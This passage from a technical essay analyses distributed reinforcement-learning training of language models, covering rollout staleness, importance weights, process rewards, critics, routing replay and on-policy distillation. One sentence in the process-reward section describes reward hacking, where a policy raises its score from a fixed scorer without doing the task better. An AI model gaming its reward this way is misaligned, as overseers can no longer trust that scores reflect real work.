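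*Evolution strategies* would go further and remove the gradient calculation. The method creates many copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on a set of tasks. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + η × average of (score × noise)

Here η sets the size of the step, and the scores are usually measured relative to their average. The update needs no backward pass. It takes a few operations per weight for each copy, however many tokens the copies generated, so the learner's share falls almost to zero. The messages also shrink, because a computer can reproduce random noise exactly from a short starting number called a seed, so each site only has to send its seeds and scores. Every site can then calculate the new weights itself, without a central learner.

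The main difficulty is that each score carries little information. Backpropagation calculates a separate gradient for every weight, whereas a copy's score is a single number for a random change to all the weights at once. The estimated direction is therefore noisy, and the method may need many more rollouts for the same improvement. The copies are also hard to serve efficiently, because rollouts from differently altered copies cannot fully share the reading of weights from memory, so each copy needs a large batch of its own. None of the runs measured above used evolution strategies. If the method worked for very large models, an operator might need more computing power in total but could spread almost all of it across distant sites.

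## Long tasks and the need for fresh data

Long tasks test how much delay the learner can tolerate, because their data is already old when the rollout ends. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench runs with the OpenHands agent, which can take more than 100 minutes and over 80 rounds of interaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, a slow rollout took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. The learner may update the weights a dozen times in that period. Whether this is a reason to move generation back into the learner's cluster depends on how much old data harms training and how much of its age comes from the distance between sites.

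### Why policy gradients assume on-policy data

RL adjusts the weights to raise the policy's expected reward. If τ is a rollout, π(τ) the probability that the current policy produces it, and R(τ) its reward, then:

expected reward = Σ π(τ) · R(τ)

The sum runs over all possible rollouts, and changing the weights changes only π(τ). The slope of π(τ) equals π(τ) times the slope of its logarithm, so the gradient is:

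gradient = Σ π(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log π(τ)

The sum over every possible rollout is too large to compute, but rollouts sampled from the current policy occur with frequency π(τ), so their simple average estimates it. Rollouts from an older policy occur with that policy's frequencies, so their simple average estimates the wrong quantity. GRPO uses advantages in place of raw rewards, which makes the estimate less noisy, but the simple average still requires rollouts from the current policy.

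An *importance weight* corrects the frequencies:

w(τ) = π_new(τ) / π_old(τ)

Suppose a coding agent can either patch a function, which works (reward 1), or rewrite the module, which fails (reward 0). The old policy patches half the time and the new one 80% of the time. A hundred rollouts from the old policy contain about 50 patches, so their average reward is about 0.5, but the new policy would average 0.8. Dividing each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one gives a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for each patch and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for each rewrite. The weighted average reward is then 50 × 1.6 / 100 = 0.8, which matches the new policy's average.

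A real rollout contains thousands of choices, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens the policy wrote. (Tool results cancel out, because a tool responds to the same history in the same way whichever policy is using it.) Products of many ratios vary enormously. If the policies differ by the same amount at each of T independent choices, and c is the average of (ratio − 1)² at one choice, the weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of:

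(1 + c)ᵀ − 1

If the old policy chooses between two options 50:50 and the new one chooses 55:45, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, so c is 0.01. The last column below gives a standard estimate of how many fresh rollouts 1,000 old ones are worth, which is 1,000 divided by one plus the variance.

| Choices in the rollout | Variance of the weight | Value of 1,000 old rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 990 |
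| 10 | 0.10 | 905 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 370 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | less than 1 |

With 1,000 choices, one or two rollouts with huge weights determine the estimate and the rest hardly count. Real policies change less evenly. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), between 80% and 95% of tokens counted as effectively on-policy when the learner made 16 updates from one batch of rollouts. But if 5% of the tokens in a 100,000-token rollout have changed, there are still 5,000 ratios to multiply.

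GRPO avoids the product by giving each token its own ratio and clipping it. This keeps the variance low but leaves an error, because a token's ratio corrects for how likely the new policy is to write that token at that point, but not for how likely it is to reach that point. The error grows as the new policy moves away from the old one, so algorithms of this type tolerate only limited staleness.

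### How much staleness comes from distance

The age of a rollout when the learner trains on it is roughly:

staleness ≈ (rollout time + transfer time) / step time

Step time is the interval between weight updates, and transfer time is the total time needed to send the new weights out and the rollout back. Suppose a rollout takes two hours, the learner updates the weights every ten minutes, and the transfers take two minutes. The rollout adds 120 / 10 = 12 updates of staleness and the transfers add 2 / 10 = 0.2, so moving the generator into the learner's building would reduce the total from 12.2 to 12. Even a 15-minute transfer, about what a full copy of a terabyte-sized model needs at 10 Gb/s, would add 1.5 updates.

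The formula leaves out the time a finished rollout spends waiting in the buffer. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a fuller version for Applied Compute, a company that trains models with RL. When the generator is slower than the learner, they get:

mean staleness = C · M / B + ρ

C is the number of rollouts in progress at once, and B is the number in a training batch. M measures how uneven the rollout lengths are. It is the average length of the longest rollout in a group divided by the average length of all rollouts. The last term, ρ, is the generator's speed as a fraction of the learner's, and accounts for the buffer. In six runs with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the full formula came within 0.3 updates of the measured staleness, which ranged from 1.3 to 3.6. Dong and colleagues assume that sending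 weights takes no time, so the delay from a distant site would add to the staleness the formula predicts.

The average length of a rollout does not appear in this formula. If every rollout takes twice as long and nothing else changes, the generator also takes twice as long to fill a batch, so the learner updates the weights half as often and staleness stays the same. The two-hour example reaches a staleness of 12 only because the generator still delivers a batch every ten minutes, which requires about 12 batches in progress at once. An operator can get fresher data by running fewer rollouts in parallel, but updates then slow down. Long tasks force this choice even at a single site. When Dong and colleagues halved the number of rollouts in progress from 240 to 120, staleness fell from 3.15 to 1.92, but each step took 137 seconds instead of 106.

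Distance matters more when steps are short. In those runs, a two-minute transfer would have increased staleness from two or three updates to about three or four.

### Training with no stale data at all

Some developers still avoid stale data completely. *DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps generation and learning strictly synchronized because asynchronous training can become unstable and produce a worse model.

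Under this rule, generation and learning take turns, and both stop during a transfer. If one pass of generation and learning takes ten minutes and a two-minute transfer follows, the system is idle for 2 / 12, or about 17%, of the time. Sending a compressed weight difference for a terabyte-sized model might take 17 seconds at 10 Gb/s, which would reduce the idle time to under 3%. Longer tasks also reduce the idle share. If generation takes two hours and learning takes ten minutes, a two-minute transfer leaves the system idle only 1.5% of the time.

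Taking turns adds more time than the transfer does. Suppose all the chips at one site, sharing both jobs, need eight minutes for generation and two for learning. If each chip instead does only one job, the fastest split assigns two thirds of the chips to generation and one third to learning. Generation then takes 12 minutes and learning takes six. Because each group waits while the other works, the pass takes 18 minutes instead of ten, and transferring data over a long link raises that to 20. This assumes that both jobs speed up in proportion to their number of chips.

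A mixed arrangement would lose less time. If half the chips are at the main site and do both jobs, while the other half only generate, generation takes eight minutes, learning takes four and the transfer takes up to two. The pass then takes at most 14 minutes, which is still up to 40% longer than at a single site, so a strict on-policy rule would give operators a good reason to put all their chips in one place.

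Letting the learner train on slightly stale rollouts removes most of this pressure. Suppose generation and learning each take ten minutes on separate chips and the transfer adds two, so a batch takes 22 minutes to go round the loop. If rollouts can be up to two updates old, the loop has three steps, or 30 minutes, to finish, and neither side waits. If they can be only one update old, the loop has 20 minutes, so each step takes 11 minutes instead of ten.

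On-policy requirements would therefore make tight coupling necessary again only if methods tolerated almost no staleness and also had short steps. A staleness limit of eight or 16 updates would constrain long tasks but hardly disadvantage a distant site.

### How much old data harms learning

Controlled experiments make the data older while keeping the rest of the training the same. Zheng and colleagues stored each rollout and trained on it once, a fixed number of updates later. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* varied how many updates the learner made from each batch. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, changed how often the generator received new weights. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, limited how many updates the learner could get ahead of the generator. Their whole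 study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. All of these experiments except the one in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* trained mainly on mathematics problems.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Lag | Result with standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates | training collapses unless the learning rate falls roughly in proportion |
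| *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* | 8 billion | 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch | average accuracy lower at 16 than at 4 for all three algorithms |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | several limits | a limit of 8 worked best |
| Zheng and colleagues | six models, 1.7 to 32 billion | 256 updates | average accuracy 2.6 to 10.6 points lower |

Zheng and colleagues ran the most extreme experiment. With plain GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6% across eight mathematics benchmarks when the data was at most three updates old, and 47.0% when it was at least 256 updates old. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 50.7% to 40.1%. When they switched off clipping, the models at first learned much faster from the old data, sometimes as fast as from fresh data, but later collapsed. The early gains show that the old rollouts still contained useful information, which clipping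 had kept the models from using.

Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million training tokens to find out what clipping removed. The tokens whose probabilities had changed most were usually those where the model had been least certain what to write. The words GRPO clipped most frequently included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a step of reasoning. Their alternative, M2PO, squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and averages these squares over the batch. It then drops the most extreme tokens until the average falls below 0.04. In the 32-billion-parameter run, at a staleness of 256, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens and M2PO dropped 0.06%. With data that old, M2PO scored between 0.5 points below and 3.6 points above GRPO with fresh data, depending on the model.

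*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports this explanation. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning from old data. The paper traces the later collapse to tokens with a negative advantage that are already much less likely under the current policy than under the old one. Pushing their probability down further destabilises training.

These results are encouraging for distant sites, but they have limits. Zheng and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, selected using the same eight benchmarks, which makes unstable methods look better than they would in practice. The rollouts were also no longer than 16,000 tokens. A model that can learn from old solutions to math problems may still learn badly from old two-hour coding sessions, where an early decision can affect hundreds of later ones.

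The number of updates doesn't fully measure how old the data is, because the distance between two policies also depends on the learning rate. Song and colleagues varied both the update interval and the learning rate in plain GRPO with no correction for staleness. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, training was stable when the generator received new weights every eight updates but collapsed when it received them every 16. Halving the learning rate made 16 stable, but 32 still failed. In the main tests, every run was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Most settings had only one run, but three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter runs at the longest interval gave the same collapse times.

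If the same rule holds at a staleness of 12, the extra 0.2 from a distant site would require lowering the learning rate by about 1.6%. If longer tasks raised staleness from two to 12, the learning rate would have to be cut to a sixth of its value, which could slow learning considerably.

Collapse can also come late. One of Song and colleagues' runs improved at first and failed only after 320 updates, so a short experiment can make an unsafe setting look safe. This makes the longest run by Khatri and colleagues valuable. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, allowing rollouts up to eight steps old, and its progress closely followed a curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. The typical rollout may have been fresher than that limit, however. Chen and colleagues allowed rollouts up to 16 steps old in two of their software-engineering runs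 with much larger models, but did not compare them with runs on fresher data.

### Rollouts that outlast an update

One way to handle rollouts that are still running when new weights arrive is to load the weights mid-rollout, as Cursor did. Hugging Face puts the interruption from these *in-flight updates* at about 1 to 10 milliseconds in PipelineRL, the library best known for the technique. In the two-hour example, the first tokens are still 12 updates old when the learner trains on them, but the last ones are almost new. If the policy generates tokens at a steady rate, their average age falls from 12 updates to about six, plus the same 0.2 for distance.

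In-flight updates mainly save time. Khatri and colleagues compared them with a system that generates a large batch and then makes several updates from it. Both reached similar final performance, but in-flight updates used much less compute because fewer machines sat idle. However, the new weights continue from a KV cache that the old weights produced, so the later tokens don't come purely from either policy. Recalculating the cache would solve this, but the generator would have to reread the whole history of every unfinished rollout at each update. In-flight updates also can't change the old policy's choices at the start of a task, which may determine whether the task succeeds.

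A *staleness cap* sets a maximum age for rollouts. If the system discards rollouts that exceed it, long tasks disappear from the training data first. Dong and colleagues simulated this with rollouts of very uneven length and a limit of one update. The generator's rollouts averaged 1,354 tokens and reached 12,080, but those the learner trained on averaged 897 and none exceeded 5,430. In the two-hour example, a limit of eight updates would exclude every rollout.

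The learner can instead slow down to stay within the limit. To keep two-hour rollouts within eight updates, updates would have to be at least 15 minutes apart, or 15 minutes and 15 seconds with a two-minute transfer. The operator could use the extra time to train on larger batches. In Dong and colleagues' runs, doubling the batch from 120 to 240 rollouts reduced staleness from 1.92 to 1.26. The time per rollout barely changed, but one update on a doubled batch usually improves the model less than two separate updates would.

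*Partial rollouts* keep the slowest attempts from holding up a batch. Once enough rollouts have finished, the generator saves the unfinished ones and resumes them in a later batch. Wang and colleagues report that the longest rollouts are often five to ten times as long as the median, so this saves a lot of waiting. They call the resulting off-policy data negligible. That is reasonable if only a few rollouts continue into a later batch, but in the two-hour example nearly all of them would, and each would contain sections from many versions of the policy.

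Resuming is harder when the task has an environment. A mathematics solution is only text, whereas a coding agent may have edited files, installed packages and left a server running. The new policy inherits this half-finished work, which Chen and colleagues classify as staleness of the environment's state. For example, the old policy may have renamed a function in half the files that use it. The new policy might never have started the renaming, but it has to finish or undo it to pass the tests. Correcting the probabilities of the new policy's own tokens doesn't help, because the mismatch is in the state it starts from. The full importance weight would in principle account for the old policy's choices, but its variance is too high for it to be useful over a rollout this long.

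The system also has to keep the environment running or save a complete copy of it, including any open programs the task depends on. An unfinished rollout is easiest to resume at the site that already has its environment. This ties the rollout to that site, but the site can be far from the learner.

### When fresh data is still off-policy

A rollout can be off-policy even if the learner and generator have the same version of the weights, because their software rounds intermediate results differently and gives the same token slightly different probabilities. Khatri and colleagues reduced this *training–inference mismatch* by calculating the last layer in 32-bit precision in both the learner and the generator. The pass rate that their model would approach with unlimited compute rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Moving the generator closer would not have produced this gain, because the two calculations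 disagree even inside one cluster. Distance could matter indirectly if an operator's remote sites have different chips that round differently.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive. In each expert layer, a router scores all the experts for every token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router selects. The token then passes through different weights, so a tiny numerical error becomes a much larger change in the output. A weight update can change the selection in the same way, so the effects of staleness and rounding add up.

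*Routing replay* removes this source of disagreement. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the learner sends the token through those same experts when it calculates probabilities and gradients. Cursor used routing replay for Composer 2 to keep long rollouts close to on-policy. The technique probably becomes less accurate as data ages, because the learner may have to use experts that the current router would no longer select.

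The record also has to travel to the learner. Its size per token is:

expert layers × experts used per layer × bytes per expert number

A model with 60 expert layers might use eight of 384 experts in each. A number up to 384 needs two bytes in a simple format, so the record takes 60 × 8 × 2 = 960 bytes per token, about 120 times the eight bytes needed for the token itself. Perfect compression that ignored the order of the eight experts would still need about 53 bits per layer, or 400 bytes per token, unless some selections were predictable from others. The learner also processes prompts and tool results, so it needs the record for those tokens too.

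A batch of 512 rollouts with 32,000 tokens each would then carry about 16 GB of routing data, more than Cursor's weight differences. With 128,000 tokens per rollout, it would carry about 63 GB, which takes 50 seconds to send at 10 Gb/s and 5 seconds at 100 Gb/s. In an asynchronous run with ten-minute steps, the slower link would be busy about 8% of the time. Rollouts finish at different times and several sites share the load, so most of the data can arrive while the learner is working on the previous batch.

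## Rewards for intermediate steps

Long tasks make it harder to learn from a rollout even when the data is fresh. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, such as whether the tests pass. A *process reward* also scores the steps that led there. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) defines the two for a rollout of T steps as:

outcome reward: R = r(s_T)

process reward: R = Σ r(s_t, a_t), summed over all steps t

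Here s_t is the situation at step t, and a_t is the action the policy takes in it. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and one early mistake ruins the task, training discourages all 200. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions caused the result.

Suppose the final reward is the sum of T equal, independent contributions, one from each action. Each action then accounts for 1/T of the reward's variance, so the number of rollouts needed to measure its effect grows in proportion to T. Going from 10 actions to 200 would take 20 times as many rollouts. Real actions depend on each other, so this is only a rough guide.

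Step-level signals can reduce that number, but they use extra compute. *AgentOPSD* (2026) points out that they bring back the overhead GRPO removed, in the form of a trained critic, a reward model or many extra rollouts. The method determines whether the learner does the extra computation.

### Scoring a finished rollout

The simplest method uses a second model whose weights stay fixed. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes an ordinary reward model as running one forward pass over the whole rollout. A *process reward model* (PRM) returns a score for each step. PRPO, which Hugging Face describes, splits the text where the policy's uncertainty jumps and uses a PRM to score each segment.

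Scoring the intermediate steps is all prefill work. The scorer needs only the rollout's text, about 128 KB for 32,000 tokens at four bytes each, and returns a short list of numbers. It never needs new weights from the learner. An operator can therefore put it at any site.

A *judge model* adds decoding because it writes an assessment before giving its scores. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a judge without step labels. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on this prediction. Trained on 3,200 examples, a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning steps.

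The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that looks for bad habits in coding agents, such as skipping regression tests after a fix. Its developers trained the judge on past human-annotated rollouts, with a reward equal to the fraction of real violations it found minus a penalty for each false alarm. Like a PRM, a judge can run far from both the generator and the learner.

A fixed scorer is open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to raise its score without doing the task better. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of process rewards. Retraining the scorer during the run would help, but would require a second learner and regular weight transfers to the scoring sites.

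### Continuing from the middle of a rollout

A system can also estimate the value of an intermediate state by sampling several continuations from it and averaging their rewards, as VinePPO does. If three of four continuations succeed from the state before an action, but only one of four succeeds from the state after it, the action probably did harm. *SAPO* (2026) describes this as trading critic training for rollout compute. Related methods choose which states to branch from. ARPO branches where the policy is most uncertain, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), and DEEP-GRPO resamples from selected "pivot" points.

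All the extra work is generation, but it is easiest to do at the site that ran the original rollout, because that site holds the KV cache. For pure text, another site could take over within seconds. A 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers might store 256 KB of cache per token, or about 8.4 GB for 32,000 tokens. Sending that takes about seven seconds at 10 Gb/s. The other site could also receive just the text and rebuild the cache in about six seconds on one H100 at 35% utilisation. As of March 2026, Hugging Face found no asynchronous library that could save the cache at a pivot without being modified.

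Environments are a stronger constraint, because continuing a coding task from a given step requires an exact copy of the sandbox at that step, and some environments can't be copied at all. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rules out this approach for robots, which can't return to an earlier state at will. The same problem affects an agent that has already sent an email or changed a live database. These limits don't require the site to be near the learner.

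### Training a critic

A *critic* is a network that predicts the final reward from any point in a rollout. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains one alongside the policy. If V(s_t) is the prediction at step t, the critic's estimate of how much that step helped is:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The factor γ discounts later rewards and is often 1. Suppose a coding agent's predicted chance of success is 0.4. Finding the faulty file raises it to 0.7, so that step gets +0.3. Deleting a configuration file then lowers it to 0.2, so that step gets −0.5. PPO usually adds up the changes from each step onward, giving less weight to distant ones. With equal weights and γ = 1, the sum is the final reward minus V(s_t).

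The critic has to learn continuously because it predicts how well the current policy will do on the rest of the task. A critic the same size as the policy therefore roughly doubles the learner's arithmetic, and updating the critic twice for each policy update, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, could almost triple it. They freeze the critic's attention layers, so the actual increase is somewhat smaller.

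In the slow-generator case from the discussion of the learner's share, doubling the learner's work raises its share from 15% to 26%, and tripling it gives 34%. In the fast-generator case, doubling the work raises the share from 58% to 73%, and tripling it gives 80%.

The two networks don't have to share a cluster, though. The critic sends the policy's learner only one number per token, about 64 MB for a batch of 16 million tokens, so an operator could in principle run the critic as a second tightly coupled job at another site. Sharing parameters between the networks takes less compute, but then they can't be split between sites. SAPO, for example, represents the policy and its value estimates in one model.

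### The cost for one group of rollouts

Take a 32-billion-parameter policy that generates eight rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, or 256,000 tokens in total. A 7-billion-parameter scorer reads them all. The operations are:

generation: 2 × 32 billion × 256,000 ≈ 16.4 × 10¹⁵

learning: 6 × 32 billion × 256,000 ≈ 49.2 × 10¹⁵

scoring: 2 × 7 billion × 256,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵

Scoring adds about 5% to the operations for generation and learning combined. The table below gives times on one H100, based on the decoding speeds in Hugging Face's survey (about 1,200 tokens per second for a 32-billion-parameter model and 6,300 for a 7-billion one) and an assumed 35% utilisation for everything else. The times exclude the extra arithmetic that attention needs in long texts.

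| Work | Operations (10¹⁵) | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the eight rollouts | 16.4 | 213 s |
| Training the policy on them | 49.2 | 142 s |
| Fixed 7B scorer, one pass | 3.6 | 10 s |
| 7B judge, writing 4,000 tokens per rollout | 4.0 | 15 s |
| Four continuations from each of four points per rollout | 131 | about 1,700 s |
| Training a 32B critic once | 49.2 | 142 s |

The continuations take so much compute because each covers half a rollout on average, so generating 16 of them is equivalent to generating eight full rollouts. If the learner trains only on the original rollouts, its share of generation and learning compute falls from 40% to 7%. The critic instead raises that share from 40% to 57%. The fixed scorer and the judge leave it at 40% and add a small third job alongside generation and learning.

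### Whether scoring holds up the loop

Hugging Face calls process rewards a new synchronisation barrier, because the learner can't use a rollout until its scores arrive. It warns that if a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored 32,000-token traces in groups of eight, one batch at a time, scoring would dominate training time. The table doesn't support that warning for a 32-billion-parameter policy, where scoring would take about 5% as long as generation even if every other chip waited for the scorer.

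The warning is more reasonable for a PRM that rereads the trace from the beginning at every step. With 50 steps and no caching, scoring would involve about 25 times as much work and take about 260 seconds, longer than generation.

Hugging Face's solution is to *pipeline* the scoring, so that each rollout is scored as soon as it finishes while the generator and learner continue with others. PRIME-RL, one of the libraries in its survey, already does this. Pipelining removes nearly all the waiting, though the amount of scoring stays the same. The 7B scorer takes about 1.3 seconds to score a 32,000-token trace, which adds about 0.002 updates of staleness if the learner updates the weights every ten minutes. A judge that writes 4,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 80 seconds, which adds about 0.13 updates.

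Continuations cause longer delays because they have to interact with the environment again. A continuation from the midpoint of a two-hour task takes about another hour, or six updates at the same pace. That delay would be just as long if the generator were next to the learner.

A critic can reduce waiting because it provides a baseline for each rollout separately, so no rollout has to wait for the rest of a group. Hou and colleagues therefore generate one rollout per prompt and train on it as soon as it finishes. This would reduce the unevenness factor M in Dong and colleagues' staleness formula to 1. If the longest rollout in a group normally takes three times as long as the average, the largest part of the staleness would fall by two thirds. That makes critics better suited to slow links, even though they enlarge the learner.

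### Fewer rollouts, but a larger learner share

Finer rewards raise the acceptance rate because eight failed attempts no longer all get the same score if some got further than others. A critic can learn from single rollouts, so there are no groups to discard. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent at Tencent this way. They started 560 rollouts for each batch and kept the first 512 to finish, an acceptance rate of 91%. The acceptance rate in Chen and colleagues' first run with GRPO was 40%.

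A better signal may also let the learner improve as much from fewer accepted rollouts. Suppose it needs half as many, and the acceptance rate doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Learning then falls to a half and generation to a quarter. In the slow-generator case, the same progress would need about 73 MW of learning instead of 146 MW, and 214 MW of generation instead of 854 MW. The learner's central cluster would be half the size, even though its share of the total power rises to 26%. If the operator instead keeps all 1,000 MW busy, the central cluster grows to about 255 MW.

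Longer rollouts can cancel part of the saving. Yang and colleagues rewarded their agent for each test it passed, which made the number of turns grow uncontrollably in earlier runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. In the main run, the average rose from 10.4 to 20.9 turns and then levelled off.

### Comparisons with outcome rewards

Recent experiments usually compare methods using equal numbers of rollouts rather than equal total compute. PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds PRM scores to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With four rollouts per problem, it matched DAPO baselines that used about twice as many, and with eight it was generally as good as DAPO with 16. According to the paper, these gains don't measure end-to-end compute efficiency. In the worked example, however, halving the group would save about 178 seconds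 of generation and learning, while scoring with a small PRM would add only five seconds. If PROGRS also matched DAPO with half the rollouts for a policy of that size, it would keep nearly all of the saving.

The evidence for critics depends more on how much compute they use. Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with batches of 128 rollouts. They compared their method, SAO, with a GRPO baseline that used the same improved clipping.

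| Method | Critic updates per batch | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO | 1 | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO | 2 | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| Single rollouts, average of past rewards | none | 79.8% | 55.3% |

With one critic update per batch, SAO had a small advantage over GRPO on one test and none on the other. The clear gain came only with two updates, which took more learner compute. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO reached 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. SAO also needed extra critic training before RL began.

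That preparation matters because an untrained critic can harm training. *Li2SAO* (2026) treats errors from an initially uncalibrated critic as the central problem of single-rollout training. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in rewards their critic explained. Without preparation, the critic's score started at −33.6, far worse than always predicting the average, and stayed negative for 30 of 58 recorded steps. After a full pass of preparation over about 14,600 tasks, the score stayed between 0.71 and 0.86.

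Even a critic that starts well can fail if the reward arrives too rarely. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compared methods on tasks that took at least 5, 10 or 15 turns, with a reward only at the end. PPO scored 90.6% on the shortest tasks, against 85.4% for GRPO. At 10 turns, PPO scored 56.3% against GRPO's 67.7%, and at 15 its critic learned no useful signal. GRPO scored 40.6% at 15 turns, while an evolution strategy, which doesn't assign credit to individual steps, scored 53.1%.

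Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when their first run, which used a pass-or-fail reward, never beat the model it started from. A later run gave 1/20 of a point for each passing test, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. This was still an outcome reward, because it came at the end, but it gave partial credit. The later run also used different tasks and a prepared critic, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone.

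### Critics in large training runs

In March 2026, Hugging Face described the field as converging on methods without critics, because a critic doubles the memory a training node needs. Several developers of long-running agents have since adopted methods with critics. Z.ai, for example, used SAO in the agentic RL of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, according to Hou and colleagues. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai gave up GRPO because the tasks ran so long that its team split each attempt into pieces, which it couldn't easily average. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3.

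KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers also chose PPO, partly because their agent software splits one session into several training samples. Their critic receives information that the policy doesn't have, including test results and later turns, which should make its predictions more accurate. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) had already preferred PPO for a research agent because a critic can estimate the value of individual tokens.

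T1 gives the best indication of what this does to the learner's share. Yang and colleagues used about half their accelerators for generation, which took about 16 minutes per step, and the rest for training, which took about 41. The learner's share was therefore about 41 / (41 + 16), or 72%, compared with 17–21% in three of Chen and colleagues' four runs. (They put a full step at about 57 minutes, the sum of the two, although they describe the phases as overlapping. This doesn't affect the share.)

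The critic explains only part of the difference. T1's critic was a full-size copy of the policy, and the two networks alternated in the same chips' memory, which slows training. The learner also used nearly all of the rollouts, which were short, growing from about 11,500 to 17,800 tokens. If the critic took half the training time, the learner share would still be about 56% without it.

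## On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* gives every token its own training signal without a critic. The policy, called the *student*, generates rollouts as it does in RL. A *teacher*, a model with fixed weights that already does the task well, then computes its own probability for each token in the rollout. The learner raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it for the rest.

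### How the teacher scores a rollout

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by a company that sells model training as a service, describes the method as a small change to an RL system. The generator samples rollouts from the student and records each token's probability. The teacher calculates its own probabilities for the same tokens in a single forward pass, since the text already exists. The advantage of each token y_t is the difference between the two logarithms:

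advantage = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens the student has already written. The learner puts these advantages into an ordinary RL update. On average, the update reduces the *reverse KL divergence* between the two models at each position:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ π_student(v) · log(π_student(v) / π_teacher(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

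The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. Training on text the teacher generated weights tokens by the teacher's probability instead, so it covers situations that arise in the teacher's text but may not arise in the student's.

Suppose the task is to calculate 5 + 2 × 3, and the student wrongly adds first and writes "7 × 3". With invented probabilities, the three tokens get these advantages:

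| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| × | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The penalty falls almost entirely on the token where the mistake happened, because once "7" is there, "× 3" is the likely continuation under both models. An outcome reward would have given all three tokens the same negative advantage.

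The student's only other option for the first token might have been "5", which the student gave a probability of 0.50 and the teacher 0.95. Writing it would have given an advantage of +0.64. The exact divergence at that position is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83, but a single sample gives either 2.30 or −0.64. A system can accept this noise and use only the sampled token, or it can compare the two models over the whole vocabulary and get 0.83 every time, which requires the teacher to send far more data.

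### How much compute it saves

The best-known result comes from Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces a table from Qwen3's technical report that compares two ways of continuing training from the same kind of starting point. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
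|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not given |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student. Training on solutions to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each, then raised it to 70%. The teacher used 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations and the student 8.2 × 10¹⁹.

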